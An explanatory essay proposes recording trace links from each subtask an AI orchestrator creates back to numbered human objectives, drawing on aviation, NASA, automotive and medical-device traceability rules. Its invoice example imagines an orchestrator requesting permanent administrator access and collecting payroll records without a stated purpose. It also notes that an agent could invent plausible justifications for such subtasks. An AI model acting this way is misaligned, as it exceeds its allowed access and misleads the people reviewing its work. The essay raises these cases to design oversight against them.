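# Requirements traceability as a model for justifying the subtasks of AI agents

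## Requirements traceability and the proposal to use it for AI subtasks

Requirements traceability is the engineering practice of recording, for each thing a system must do, which larger purpose it serves and which parts of the finished system carry it out. Engineers who build aircraft, spacecraft, cars and medical devices routinely keep such records, often because a regulator or customer demands them. A big project can have thousands of requirements, and the person who wrote one may have left by the time somebody asks what it was for. The same question arises about each subtask when an AI system splits up a goal and hands the parts to other AI agents. One proposal is to answer it by keeping the same kind of records.

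### The basic terms

A requirement states something a system must do or a limit it must stay within. Engineers write requirements in layers, with broad ones at the top and detailed ones below. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines traceability as a "discernible association between two or more logical entities", and gives requirements, system elements, verifications and tasks as examples of these entities. An association that has been written down is called a *trace link*. The higher item in the link is the *parent* and the lower one is the *child*.

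An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, can serve as an example. The top-level system requirement, SYS-1, is that the pump must stop within one second of air entering the line. SYS-1 links down to two software requirements. Under SW-1, the software must read the air sensor ten times a second, and under SW-2, it must cut power to the motor within half a second of a bad reading. SW-1 links down to a piece of code that reads the sensor and a test that counts the readings, which makes four links in all.

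*Bidirectional traceability* means that an engineer can follow these links in both directions, and each direction reveals a different fault. An engineer who follows the links down from SYS-1 finds nothing under SW-2, because nobody has written the code for the motor. SW-2 is therefore a *childless requirement*. NASA has also called such requirements "widowed". In a note to an older version of its software rules, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, it told projects to identify "orphaned or widowed requirements (no parent or no child)" that come with reused software. Suppose the programmer has also written a function that sends each day's sensor readings to the manufacturer. The engineer who tries to trace that function up to a requirement finds none, so the function is an *orphan*. It may be useful, harmless or neither, but nobody has recorded what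 it is for.

A link reaches only one level up, so one has to follow the chain to its end to find out whether an item serves the top requirement. If someone writes a test for the upload function, the test has a parent and so is not an orphan, but its chain stops at the function and never reaches SYS-1.

NASA's *SWE-052*, the agency's current rule on the subject, makes the project manager responsible for six sets of links in the more critical classes of software. These links connect higher-level requirements to software requirements, design to code, and software requirements to the design, the tests or other verifications, the system's known hazards, and recorded defects. The links need not be one to one, since one requirement can have several tests and one test can check several requirements. Engineers usually keep them in a matrix, where an empty cell points to a gap. NASA wants the links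 traced in both directions because a missing item means that the product may not do its job, and an extra one adds complexity and more places for something to go wrong.

In aviation software, a "derived requirement" is one that developers add during development and that does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement. Engineers in other fields often use the term for any requirement they have worked out from a parent requirement.

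### Where the practice came from

The idea of requirements traceability is about as old as software engineering. At the 1968 NATO conference that helped to name the field, the computer scientist Brian Randell compared three design projects and praised each for leaving visible marks of the design process in the system itself. By 1984, an IEEE standard defined a software specification as traceable only if the origin of each requirement was clear and later documents could refer to each one. The American military then required its contractors to trace requirements. Jarke (1998), in *Requirements Tracing*, dates broad enforcement to the Defense Department's standard 2167A in the 1980s and calls the result "defensive traceability". According to Jarke, its less enthusiastic users saw it mostly as a costly protection against criticism and lawsuits.

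By the early 1990s, standards required traceability and vendors sold tools that were supposed to provide it, but projects still did it badly. Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein studied why and published their analysis in 1994. They distinguished tracing after the specification, which follows a requirement forward into design, code and tests, from tracing before the specification, which follows it back to its source, such as a customer's complaint, a meeting or a law. They found that most of the problems were in tracing before the specification. Engineers could often say which code met a requirement but not who had wanted it or why. Four years later, Jarke still judged tracing after the specification "much better understood" than tracing before it.

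Gotel and Finkelstein's remedy was to record people as well as documents. Their "contribution structures" show who contributed to a requirement and in what role, so that someone with a question years later knows whom to ask. For *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*, Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues reviewed 67 publications on tracing requirements to their origins and interviewed ten practitioners. Seven mentioned finding a requirement's origin to understand it or judge its importance. Only two mentioned finding a person who could answer questions, although that use appears often in the research literature. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common either use is, but they suggest that tracing requirements to people gets less attention in practice than researchers think it deserves.

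Gotel and Finkelstein also distinguished the people who provide trace links from the people who use them. These are often different people, which partly explains why the records are poor. Jarke remarks that developers are "not exactly known for their love of documentation" and may fear that managers will use the traces to judge their work or replace them.

### Orchestrators, subagents and lost purposes

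An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as running commands or editing files. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides an objective into subtasks and assigns them to other agents. A *subagent* carries out a subtask that an orchestrator or another subagent has given it. In the design that *AOrchestra* (2026) describes, the orchestrator can act directly, delegate a subtask, or finish. To delegate, it creates a new subagent from an instruction, some context, a set of tools and a model. None of these four components is specifically for stating the purpose of the work. The orchestrator can include the purpose in the instruction or the context, but the subagent is complete without it.

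Leaving it out does little harm when there is one handoff and the orchestrator is watching, but the harm can grow with several handoffs. Suppose a person asks an orchestrator to make a website load faster without removing any features. The orchestrator tells a subagent to reduce the size of the pages. That subagent tells another to delete scripts that nobody uses. The second subagent deletes a script that few visitors trigger, but that script reads pages aloud to blind visitors. Each instruction followed sensibly from the one before, but the orchestrator left out the condition about features at the first handoff, so the second subagent never saw it.

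Information is also deliberately left out when a subagent reports back to its parent agent. In the framework that *Orchestral AI* (2026) presents, a subagent sifts through material that may be irrelevant and returns only the essential part. This leaves the parent agent room for planning, since a model can attend to only a limited amount of text. But in the website case, a summary reading "unused scripts deleted, pages 30% smaller" would give the parent agent no cause for alarm. Published measurements don't show how often purposes get lost like this in working systems, and such data would make the case for tracing easier to judge.

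Even good activity logs do not fill the gap. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) carefully defines what such a log could contain, for use in training orchestrators. An *orchestration trace* is a graph $G = (V, E, \ell)$. The set $V$ holds events: the orchestrator's decisions, calls to subagents, uses of tools, messages, returned summaries, and the points where results are combined. The edges $E$ connect the events, and the function $\ell$ labels each event with the agent that performed it, the agent's role and the content. The graph is a line when one agent works alone, and it branches and joins when there are several. It shows who asked for the work, for example that the orchestrator called the first subagent and that the first subagent called the second. It shows which part of the objective the work serves only if an agent happened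 to mention this in a message.

### The proposal

The proposal is to record that second relation. A human writes the top-level objective and its limits as numbered statements. Any agent that creates a subtask then records which statement the subtask serves, no matter how many handoffs have occurred. The system flags each subtask that isn't linked to a statement.

Extending traceability from engineering to AI subtasks requires little formal change, because NASA's definition already includes tasks among the things a link can join. The engineering terms carry over as follows.

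| Engineering | AI system |
|---|---|
| Customer or system requirement | Numbered statement in the top-level objective |
| Lower-level requirement | Subtask |
| Code or other design output | Work that a subagent produces |
| Test of a requirement | Check that a subtask did what its parent needed |
| Trace link | Recorded association between a subtask and the statement it serves |
| Orphan | Subtask that names no parent |
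| Childless requirement | Statement that no subtask serves |
| Engineer who adds a requirement | Orchestrator or subagent that creates a subtask |
| Customer | Human principal, the person who set the objective |

The system in *OrchVis* (2025) may be the closest existing one to the proposal. The user first confirms a set of goals, and an orchestrating agent assigns subgoals to subagents by comparing what each task needs with each subagent's tools and past performance. A verifier then tests every subgoal against machine-checkable conditions, reports whether the subagents have achieved it along with a satisfaction score, and flags conflicts for the user. This mostly traces downward from goals to results. The proposal adds upward tracing, which starts from a piece of work to look for a goal it serves.

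The proposal also has the weakness that Gotel and Finkelstein found in requirements traceability. The links begin at the written statements, so if a statement misreports what the person wanted, every subtask can have a parent and the whole plan can still serve the wrong goal.

The largest difference between the two settings, though, is who makes the record and how fast. Engineers write requirements over months, and other people check them. NASA's handbook calls for an evaluation of the traces, "independently if possible", and for engineers who introduce a requirement of their own to seek agreement from the level above. After the formal requirements review, a control board must approve changes. An orchestrator can create a dozen subtasks in a few minutes and set subagents to work on them at once, without a board's approval. It also states what each subtask is for, so the evidence comes from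 the system being examined. Developers' distaste for paperwork is no longer an obstacle, because an agent can add a link in a few words, but the agent can just as easily produce a plausible parent for a pointless subtask.

### An example: supplier invoices

A company finds that 4% of the invoices it handles from suppliers contain errors, and gives an orchestrator an objective in four statements:

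- **O-1:** Cut the error rate in supplier invoices from 4% to 1%.
- **C-1:** Do so by 31 March.
- **C-2:** Spend at most $20,000.
- **C-3:** Do not change payment terms.

O-1 is the result the company wants, and the other three limit how the orchestrator may reach it. Payment terms are the conditions the company has agreed with each supplier, such as how many days it has to pay. The orchestrator creates 12 subtasks and records a parent for ten of them, but it cannot name one for the other two. None of the 12 subtasks protects C-3.

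| Subtask | Work to do | Parent named |
|---|---|---|
| T-1 | Measure the current error rate on a sample of recent invoices | O-1 |
| T-2 | Sort the errors in the sample by cause | O-1 |
| T-3 | Compare each new invoice automatically with its purchase order | O-1 |
| T-4 | Correct duplicate and outdated entries in the supplier database | O-1 |
| T-5 | Reject invoices with missing or badly formed fields | O-1 |
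| T-6 | Send suppliers a standard invoice template | O-1 |
| T-7 | Collect payroll records | None |
| T-8 | Try out the new checks on last year's invoices | O-1 |
| T-9 | Draw up a schedule with weekly milestones up to 31 March | C-1 |
| T-10 | Track spending against the $20,000 limit | C-2 |
| T-11 | Request permanent administrator access to the accounting system | None |
| T-12 | Measure the error rate again after the changes | O-1 |

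## What safety standards require when a requirement has no parent

In the invoice example, two of the 12 subtasks have no parent: collecting payroll records (T-7) and requesting permanent administrator access (T-11). Safety-critical industries have had rules for such items for decades. A developer can generally keep a requirement that has no parent, but has to declare it, explain it, and show it to people who know more about the whole system. Aviation has the most detailed version of this rule, though its name for these requirements is confusing.

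### The links in aviation software

Most developers of commercial aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178C. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published it in December 2011, and it is still the current version in 2026. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, accepts the standard under its Advisory Circular 20-115D as one way to show that software complies with FAA rules. Developers may use another method if the regulator agrees.

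Before developers apply the standard, safety engineers assign the software a level based on the worst harm it could cause if it malfunctions. Level A software could contribute to a catastrophic failure. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures, and Level E software has no effect on safety and no objectives to meet.

Suppose systems engineers decide that an aircraft must warn its pilots when its airspeed falls below 120 knots. The software developers take this system requirement as given. They first turn it into high-level requirements, which describe how the software should behave at its boundary with the rest of the system. Then they write low-level requirements, which contain enough detail for programmers to write the code directly from them, according to Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*.

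| Item | Example | Must link up to | Software levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement | Compare the airspeed with 120 knots ten times a second and turn on the warning if it is lower | System requirement | A to D |
| Low-level requirement | Read the airspeed from the sensor's memory address every tenth of a second | High-level requirement | A to C |
| Source code | The function that reads this address | Low-level requirement | A to C |
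| Test case | Supply a reading of 119 knots and expect the warning to turn on | The requirement it tests | A to D for high-level requirements, A to C for low-level ones |

Developers must be able to follow all these links in both directions. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, the previous version of the standard implied this requirement without making it clear, but reviewers checked both directions anyway.

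Tests also have their own chain of links. A test case gives the inputs and the expected outcome, a test procedure gives the steps for running the case, and a test result records what happened. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains the purpose of each link. A reviewer uses the links from requirements to cases to check that every requirement has a test. The links from cases to procedures show whether the developers turned every case into steps, and the links from procedures to results show whether they ran every procedure.

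Less critical software needs fewer trace links. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument behind DO-178C level by level. At Level D, developers must show that the high-level requirements trace to the system requirements and that the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements. They can skip the layers in between, because DO-178C dropped the Level D objectives for low-level requirements and source code. An unneeded function in Level D software can therefore go unnoticed, since nobody has to link the code to anything.

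Level C also covers the low-level requirements and the code. Level B adds independence, which means that someone other than an item's developer must carry out certain checks on it. Holloway and Graydon list ten such checks on the requirements, code and data. Checking the trace links is not among them, so DO-178C lets developers check their own links. The list does include the harder judgment of whether the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, and whoever makes it must also check that the developers have properly handled any requirements they added themselves.

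At Level A, developers also have to account for instructions added by the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor. Compilers sometimes add instructions that correspond to nothing in the source code. Developers have to find these and verify them separately, even though no person decided to add them.

### Finding code that serves no requirement

In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) divides the case for a set of high-level requirements into two claims. The first is that everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the high-level requirements. The second is that the system requirements call for everything in the high-level requirements, so nothing is extraneous. Developers support the first claim by tracing downward and the second by tracing upward.

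The same reasoning applies further down, to the code. DO-178C calls code that traces to no requirement "extraneous code". This includes dead code, which results from a design error. It does not include "deactivated code", which traces to a requirement but is not meant to run on this aircraft. Code for an optional instrument that the airline did not buy is one example.

A trace link is only as reliable as the judgment of the person who recorded it, so DO-178C gives developers a second way to find extraneous code, called structural coverage analysis. They run the tests written from the requirements, record which code ran, and investigate the code that did not. At Level C, they look for statements that never ran. At Level B, they also check that each decision has evaluated to both true and false, and at Level A, that each condition in a decision has changed the outcome by itself.

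Only tests based on requirements count, as Pothon points out. Otherwise a programmer could write a test for a stray function, and the function would no longer show up as a gap. When these tests leave some code unrun, the developers have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may be deactivated or extraneous. They normally have to remove extraneous code.

This analysis would miss an unneeded function that runs each time the program starts, because the function would also run during the tests. Only its missing link to a requirement would expose it.

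### Two meanings of "derived requirement"

Some requirements have no parent for a good reason. According to Rushby, developers writing the software may discover a condition for which the system requirements define no behavior, or find that the required behavior is impossible under some conditions. Someone then has to decide what the software should do.

The resulting requirements are what aviation calls *derived requirements*, which Michael Holloway, a researcher at NASA, describes as "explicitly not derived from higher level ones". In other fields, the term commonly means a requirement that engineers have worked out from another one. Jama Software (2022), which sells tools for managing requirements, gives the example of a car that must be light because it must be able to travel very fast, so the requirement for speed is the parent of the requirement for lightness.

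*Explicate ’78* (Holloway 2015, reprinted in the 2018 report) calls the aviation term "derived requirement" a "frequent source of confusion". Newcomers often assume that it means a requirement derived from a higher one. Rushby calls the name "peculiar" for the same reason. Some members of the committee that wrote DO-178C tried to change the term and failed.

An engineer who takes "derived" in its everyday sense will assume that a derived requirement has a parent by definition, and will see no need to explain it or show it to anyone. This misreading can do harm because derived requirements are the ones that most need an explanation.

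Under DO-178C, a requirement that traces to a parent still counts as derived if it specifies behavior beyond what the parent calls for. Suppose a developer writes a requirement to turn on the warning below 120 knots and also to push the aircraft's nose down. It traces to the system requirement for a warning, but nobody at the system level asked for software that moves the aircraft. DO-178C's wording makes this point much harder to miss, but Pothon argues that it did not really change the definition, because the previous version already allowed the same reading.

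### From derived requirement to safety assessment

The low-speed warning can also show how a derived requirement creates a hazard. The developers notice that the airspeed sensor sometimes drops out briefly, which no system requirement covers. They add a derived requirement that, when there is no valid reading, the software must use the last valid one for up to ten seconds before reporting a failure. This keeps the warning from flickering, and it looks harmless to a programmer.

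But the aircraft has a second airspeed sensor. The systems engineers planned for the warning to switch to it as soon as the software reports that the first has failed, and the new requirement delays that report by ten seconds. If the first sensor fails at 127 knots while the aircraft is losing two knots per second, the aircraft slows to 120 knots after 3.5 seconds, but the software is still using the old reading of 127, so the pilots hear no warning. By the time the software switches sensors, the aircraft is down to 107 knots and the warning is 6.5 seconds late.

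The programmers could implement this requirement perfectly and the software could pass every test of it. Only someone who knows about the second sensor and what the systems engineers expected of it could see the problem.

DO-178C requires developers to identify a requirement with no parent as derived, write down why it exists, and pass it to the people responsible for the system, including those who carry out the safety assessment. This applies even at Level D, though only to high-level requirements. The previous version already required developers to send derived requirements to the safety assessment. DO-178C explicitly adds that they must write down the reason and send the requirements to the other systems engineers as well.

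The FAA also tells its engineers to look for "explicit feedback" from the systems side on derived requirements, and for evidence that the exchange took place, so sending the requirement is not enough. For the low-speed warning, the safety assessors might let the software keep using the old reading but require it to report the dropout immediately. In Rushby's account, the systems engineers can also add to or adjust the system requirements. The developers' requirement would then have a parent.

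This step matters because DO-178C contains no safety analysis of its own. Holloway and Graydon found that its implicit argument reduces safety to correctness. If the requirements are sufficient to keep the aircraft safe and the software meets them, the software is safe. Developers are responsible for meeting the requirements, but showing that the requirements are sufficient depends on a separate safety process. If the safety assessors never see a derived requirement, nobody has shown that the requirements are sufficient, and testing the software against them will not reveal the gap.

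Aircraft accidents suggest that the errors that get through tend to be in what engineers asked the software to do. According to Rushby, as of 2015 nobody had traced a serious airplane incident to faulty software, though investigators had traced some to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, investigators again criticized the design and safety assessment of a flight-control function rather than its coding. These cases don't prove that sending derived requirements to safety assessors prevents accidents, since nobody has compared aircraft developed with and without the practice.

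### NASA, cars and medical devices

NASA's rule SWE-052 is in revision D of its software engineering requirements, the latest revision listed in NASA's handbook. The links the rule requires depend on the class of the software. Roughly, Classes A to C cover software for crewed spaceflight, robotic missions and mission support, Class D covers research and engineering software, and Class F covers office and business systems.

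| Link | Classes A, B and C | Class D | Class F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level requirements to software requirements | Required | Not required | Required |
| Software requirements to system hazards | Required | Required | Not required |
| Software requirements to design | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Design to code | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Software requirements to tests or other verifications | Required | Required | Required |
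| Software requirements to recorded defects | Required | Required | Required |

For Class D, engineers have to link software requirements to hazards but not to any higher requirement, so this rule gives nobody a reason to notice a requirement with no parent. They do have to consider whether a requirement bears on a hazard, which is arguably more urgent.

When engineers find an orphan, NASA wants the project team to discuss whether it is necessary with the assurance staff, who check the developers' work. If it is, the team must confirm that adding the missing requirement above it is within the project's scope and is not "gold plating", meaning functions that nobody needs, before adding it. The assurance staff also search the trace links for orphans, gaps and circular links, and check that the reasons are clear.

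NASA also lets a project keep a requirement that does not trace directly to a higher one, as long as the project justifies it. In NASA's example, a design divides the software into separate programs that have to exchange data. The engineers then need requirements for the interfaces between the programs, which the system requirements don't cover. NASA suggests linking these interface requirements either to the design decision that made them necessary or to a general requirement such as "system implementation". The design decision is the better parent because it shows a later reader why the interface exists, whereas engineers could link almost anything to "system implementation".

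ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its current edition dates from 2018, and a third is in preparation. Engineers must link each safety requirement to its source at the level above, to the lower-level requirements or design elements that implement it, and to the plan for verifying it. The standard uses "derived" in its everyday sense, unlike aviation standards, so a company that supplies both car and aircraft makers has to keep the two meanings separate. If engineers find a hazard during system design that none of the vehicle's safety goals covers, they have to take it back to the hazard analysis that produced those goals.

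For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its fullest advice on tracing in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). In 2025 the agency replaced the section on software used in manufacturing but kept the advice on tracing. The guidance recommends tracing software requirements to and from system requirements, and to the results of the risk analysis. Developers should check that every part of the design traces to a requirement, partly to find out where the requirements are insufficient. An orphan may therefore be a sign that somebody forgot to write its parent. The guidance is not binding, but since February 2026 the FDA's binding quality rules have incorporated another international standard, ISO 13485. That standard requires manufacturers to document how they will trace the results of design work to the requirements they started from.

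### Who should review an AI's subtasks

All four sets of rules let a project keep some items that have no parent at first, and all four refer those items to people with a wider view of the system than the person who wrote them. A software developer cannot be expected to know about the second airspeed sensor, but systems engineers and safety assessors can.

When a subtask has no parent, the agent that created it should therefore not approve it. If a subagent created the subtask, the orchestrator, which has the whole plan, may be able to identify a purpose that the subagent could not. But if the orchestrator created it, as with T-11, someone outside the plan has to decide whether to approve it. The orchestrator might justify administrator access as a way to make the supplier database easier to correct. The company's security staff would know that the same account can change suppliers' bank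 details, and that permanent access would outlast the project's deadline of 31 March.

Aviation also has systems engineers check whether the new requirement fits the rest of the system and safety assessors check whether it could cause harm. A reviewer of AI subtasks could easily treat these as one question. The person who set the invoice objective can say whether payroll records would help reduce errors, but may not know which privacy rules apply to those records, so a second reviewer may be necessary.

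Many companies that use AI agents have nobody in the second role. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would work poorly in a field where software developers usually write their own requirements, because the standard relies on others to get the system requirements right. An orchestrator is in much the same position, since it decides for itself what work the objective requires. Copying aviation's traceability links without its safety assessment would leave out the part that catches the hazard.

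Holloway and Graydon also ask whether aviation can keep software development and safety assessment separate as software takes over more functions and becomes more connected to the rest of the aircraft. Keeping them separate is even harder with AI agents because they work so fast. An aircraft doesn't carry passengers while its developers wait for an answer about a derived requirement, but an orchestrator could easily get its administrator access before anyone reads the request. The review therefore helps only if the subtask waits for it.

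Another AI agent could do some of this reviewing, but only if it has information the first one lacks, such as the company's security rules or a list of the other systems that depend on the accounting software. A second copy of the same model with the same instructions would have no more information than the first.

DO-178C's broader definition of a derived requirement also suggests that reviewers should look at some subtasks that do have a parent. T-5, rejecting invoices with missing or badly formed fields, lists O-1 as its parent and may well reduce errors. But if the payment period restarts when a supplier resubmits a rejected invoice, the supplier waits longer for its money. The orchestrator would in effect have changed the payment terms, which C-3 forbids. A system that flags only subtasks with no parent would miss T-5.

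## Recording a link when each subtask is created

An agent can record which part of an objective a subtask serves only if someone has written the parts down separately. Suppose the company in the invoice example had put its goal and all three limits into one sentence. Ten of the 12 subtasks would link to that sentence, and a reader couldn't tell from the links that no subtask protects the payment terms. When the limit on payment terms is listed separately as C-3, anyone can see that no subtask links to it.

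### Writing the objective

People tend to pack several demands into one request. GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* gives a sample request to an AI coding agent about a web page that lists orders. Split into numbered statements, it would read:

- **E-1:** Add a way to export the orders as a CSV file, which a spreadsheet can open.
- **E-2:** Keep the current filters.
- **E-3:** Keep the current rules about who may do what.
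- **E-4:** Export only the rows that the signed-in user can see.
- **E-5:** Do not change the data that other programs already receive from the page.

E-1 is the only requirement to add something new. The other four are limits, and each needs its own number because an agent can respect one and break another. E-2 and E-3 come from the same sentence of the original request, but an agent could easily keep the filters and still let the wrong people download orders.

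A requirement's wording also affects how easily it can be checked. Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool, writes requirements in a pattern called EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax: "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]". In the example from Kiro's *Concepts*, when a user submits a form with invalid data, the system shall display errors next to the relevant fields. A programmer can turn that into a test almost word for word. The pattern suits C-2 less well because a spending limit always applies, so there is no event to put after "when". C-2 is easy to check because it gives a number. A sample report on the documentation site Mintlify fixes a vague requirement the same way, replacing "fast login" with a login that takes under 200 milliseconds in 95% of cases.

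The whole list also needs a version number. If the company lowers the budget to $15,000, the list becomes version 2. A subtask whose record cites version 1 was created under the old budget, and somebody should check whether it still makes sense.

### What the record contains

Seven fields cover most of what a later reader would want to know about a subtask. For T-4, the record might look like this:

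| Field | Entry for T-4 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask | T-4: Correct duplicate and outdated entries in the supplier database | What is the work? |
| Parent | O-1 | Which statement does it serve? |
| Reason | Invoices get the wrong details when staff copy them from an old entry | How should it help? |
| Assumptions | Old entries cause a large share of the errors | What would make it pointless? |
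| Author | Orchestrator | Who decided this? |
| Time | 3 February, 10:14 | What could the author have known? |
| Objective version | 1 | Which wording did the author see? |

The reason and the assumptions take the most effort to write. An agent could enter "reduces errors" for nearly any subtask, so a useful reason has to explain how the work leads to the result. Other agents can then check the assumptions. If T-2, which sorts the errors by cause, shows that old entries account for only one error in fifty, the orchestrator can drop T-4. If the record listed only the parent, T-4 would look as well justified as before. The agent may have had a different reason from the one it wrote down.

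Subagents can create subtasks too, and it is worth recording both the immediate parent and the top statement for each one. Suppose the subagent working on T-4 creates T-4.1, to find suppliers with two entries, and T-4.2, to merge the entries. Recording T-4 as the parent lets a reader see which task the merging belongs to. If O-1 is recorded as well, the reader can see what the merging is ultimately for without following the chain, even if a link higher up is missing. When every subtask has one parent, software can fill in the top statement by following the chain, so the agent can't enter the wrong one.

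T-4.2 could still break C-3 even if it had both links. A supplier's two entries may list different payment terms, say 30 days in one and 60 in the other, and an agent that merges them may keep the wrong terms. Payment terms don't appear anywhere in the chain from T-4.2 to O-1, so each subagent needs the full numbered list of statements, including the ones its own subtask doesn't serve.

Some subtasks serve more than one statement. T-8 tries out the new checks on last year's invoices, and if it also compared the payment terms before and after, it would serve O-1 and C-3. The agent should be able to record several links for a subtask, but it should have to give a separate reason for each. Otherwise, a cautious agent could list all four statements every time. One test of a link is whether anybody would still want that part of the work if the company dropped the statement. Without C-2, for example,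 nobody would need T-10 to track spending against the limit.

The rule for links to limits should be stricter than the rule for links to goals: a subtask should link to a limit only if it enforces or checks that limit. Every subtask has to obey C-3, so if obeying it were enough for a link, all 12 subtasks would link to C-3, and it would never show up as childless even if no subtask enforced or checked it.

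Subtask size matters because a large subtask can hide a step that deserves its own explanation. SkillsMP's *Implementation Tasks Generator*, a community tool in the style of Kiro, is meant to produce tasks that take one to three hours. But duration is a poor guide for AI agents, because an agent could download a company's payroll records in seconds. A better rule might be to require a new record whenever an agent hands work to another agent, or needs data or permissions that the existing subtask doesn't cover. Under that rule, T-4 could not be expanded to include permanent administrator access without a new record. Recording every command would be safer in principle, but it would produce thousands of entries that nobody reads.

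Someone also has to write the link. Only the agent that creates a subtask has direct information about its purpose at that moment, and any other agent has to infer the purpose from the wording. But the creating agent also favors its own plan, or at least has no reason to doubt it. The two best-known tools for this kind of tracing in AI-assisted programming differ in who writes the link.

### Spec Kit and Kiro

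Spec Kit is a free toolkit that GitHub announced in September 2025. It works with more than 30 AI coding agents and reached version 1.0.0 a year after its first commit, according to GitHub's *Spec Kit*. The user describes what to build and why, and the agent writes a specification, then a technical plan based on the specification, then a list of tasks based on the plan. The specification, plan and task list are in separate files.

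Each task has a number, and many also have a label such as "US1", for the first user story in the specification. A user story is a short account of something a user wants to do, such as resetting a password. Context7's *spec kit* shows a typical entry, task T012, which creates a user model for story 1. A story label is a coarse trace link, because a story can involve several requirements.

The *analyze* command makes the finer links. The user runs it after the agent writes the tasks and before the agent writes any code. A language model reads the files and matches each task to one or more requirements or stories, using identifiers where it finds them and key phrases where it doesn't. It then lists requirements without tasks and tasks without requirements. It doesn't change any files, so the user has to fix any problems in the originals. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* includes *analyze* in the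 full procedure for production features but not in the shorter one for small features.

Mintlify's sample report is for a login system. No task covers the requirement that people be able to export their personal data. The report marks the requirement for locking accounts as partly covered, because task T021 locks accounts but no task unlocks them. Two tasks match no requirement: T043, which adds explanatory comments to the code, and T048, which checks that the instructions for new users work. The report marks both as acceptable.

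Those two approvals look harmless, but the model that found the orphans also excused them, without the outside review that aviation requires.

Analyze would also need some adapting for an objective like the one about invoices. GitHub instructs the model to count only what somebody can build and to leave out results that people can measure only after launch, such as halving the number of support requests. O-1 is such a result, and eight of the 12 subtasks have it as their parent. The company would first have to write requirements below O-1, such as comparing each invoice with its purchase order, and link the subtasks to those.

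In June 2026, Spec Kit gained a second check called *converge*, which runs after the agent has written the code. The model compares the code with the specification, the plan and the tasks, and adds a new task for each gap. According to BenBtg's *feat* (2026), the code change that introduced the command, each new task cites its source and the type of gap: missing, partial, contradicts or unrequested. An "unrequested" item is an orphan in the code. The user repeats the build and the check until converge finds no more gaps. The tasks that converge adds have better trace records than many of the original tasks, since they give both a source and a gap type, which is close to a reason.

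Kiro also produces files for requirements, design and tasks, but it makes its links earlier. Swaminathan and Singh write in *Introducing Kiro* that it "links each to requirements" as it generates the tasks. In Smithery's *Kiro*, a community imitation of the tool, for example, the task "Set up project structure and core interfaces" ends with the line "Requirements: 1.1". A person can look up requirement 1.1 and judge whether the task serves it. That is easier than checking a match that a model inferred afterward from similar wording, though the link still comes from the system that wrote the task.

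Kiro also records which tasks depend on which others. Its *Specs* page explains that Kiro groups independent tasks into "waves" and runs the tasks in each wave at the same time. These dependencies, which are easy to confuse with trace links, determine the order of the work but don't explain why the company wants each subtask. In the invoice example, T-8 has to wait for T-3 because nobody can try out checks that don't exist yet. An orchestrator could schedule T-7, the payroll subtask, without knowing what it is for. Kiro's *Parallel Task Execution, Quick Plan, and Requirements Analysis* adds that each wave runs its tasks in isolated contexts, so an agent working on one task can't count on learning that task's purpose from the others.

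In both tools, a model usually writes the requirements as well as the tasks. Swaminathan and Singh give Kiro the prompt "Add a review system for products", and it produces user stories for viewing, creating, filtering and rating reviews. If the user never wanted filters, the task of building them still links to a requirement. Kiro normally asks the user to confirm the requirements before it moves on to the design, so the user can remove that story. Its Quick Spec option skips the approvals and generates all three files at once, so every task may be correctly linked to requirements that no person has read.

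The documentation for Spec Kit and Kiro describes the matching but doesn't say how accurate it is. GitHub instructs the model behind analyze to produce consistent results when the files haven't changed, but an instruction can't guarantee this. Two engineers could measure the accuracy by matching a few hundred tasks to requirements by hand and comparing their links with the model's. They should count missed matches and invented matches separately. If the model misses a real match, someone wastes a few minutes on a false alarm, but if it invents one, an orphan disappears from the list and nobody looks at it.

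### Records of what an agent did

Much of the research on tracing AI agents concerns a different kind of record, *execution provenance*, which covers what an agent did, which data it used and how these are connected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on the subject. It describes a run as a graph, much like an orchestration trace, except that pieces of information, such as documents and tool outputs, have their own nodes alongside the agent's steps.

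Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced a decision from what justifies it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. They use the term *evidence tracing* for the part of the graph that shows which evidence supports or contradicts which claim. This comes closer to recording why an agent acted, but it leaves out the purpose of the action. Evidence that two database entries belong to the same supplier can justify the claim that they are duplicates, but whether merging them serves anything the company asked for depends on the objective.

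AgentTrails, a prototype from New York University, shows how much one can recover from an ordinary log. It needs no cooperation from the agent, since it works from the log after the run is over. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, start with the data that each tool call produced. Let $e_j$ be a piece of data from call $j$, and let $K(e_j)$ be the set of strings that identify it, such as a filename or web address. The system links $e_j$ to a later call $i$ if the input to that call mentions one of those strings:

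$$K(e_j) \cap \text{refs}(\text{input}_i) \neq \emptyset, \quad j < i$$

Suppose the third call in the invoice project saves a file named suppliers.csv and the seventh call opens it. Both calls contain the filename, so AgentTrails links the file to the seventh call. Weaker clues, such as a value that appears in two places, produce only candidate links. A language model then proposes corrections, and the system rejects any that refer to items that don't exist or put an effect before its cause. Exact links, candidates and the model's corrections stay distinguishable in the finished graph.

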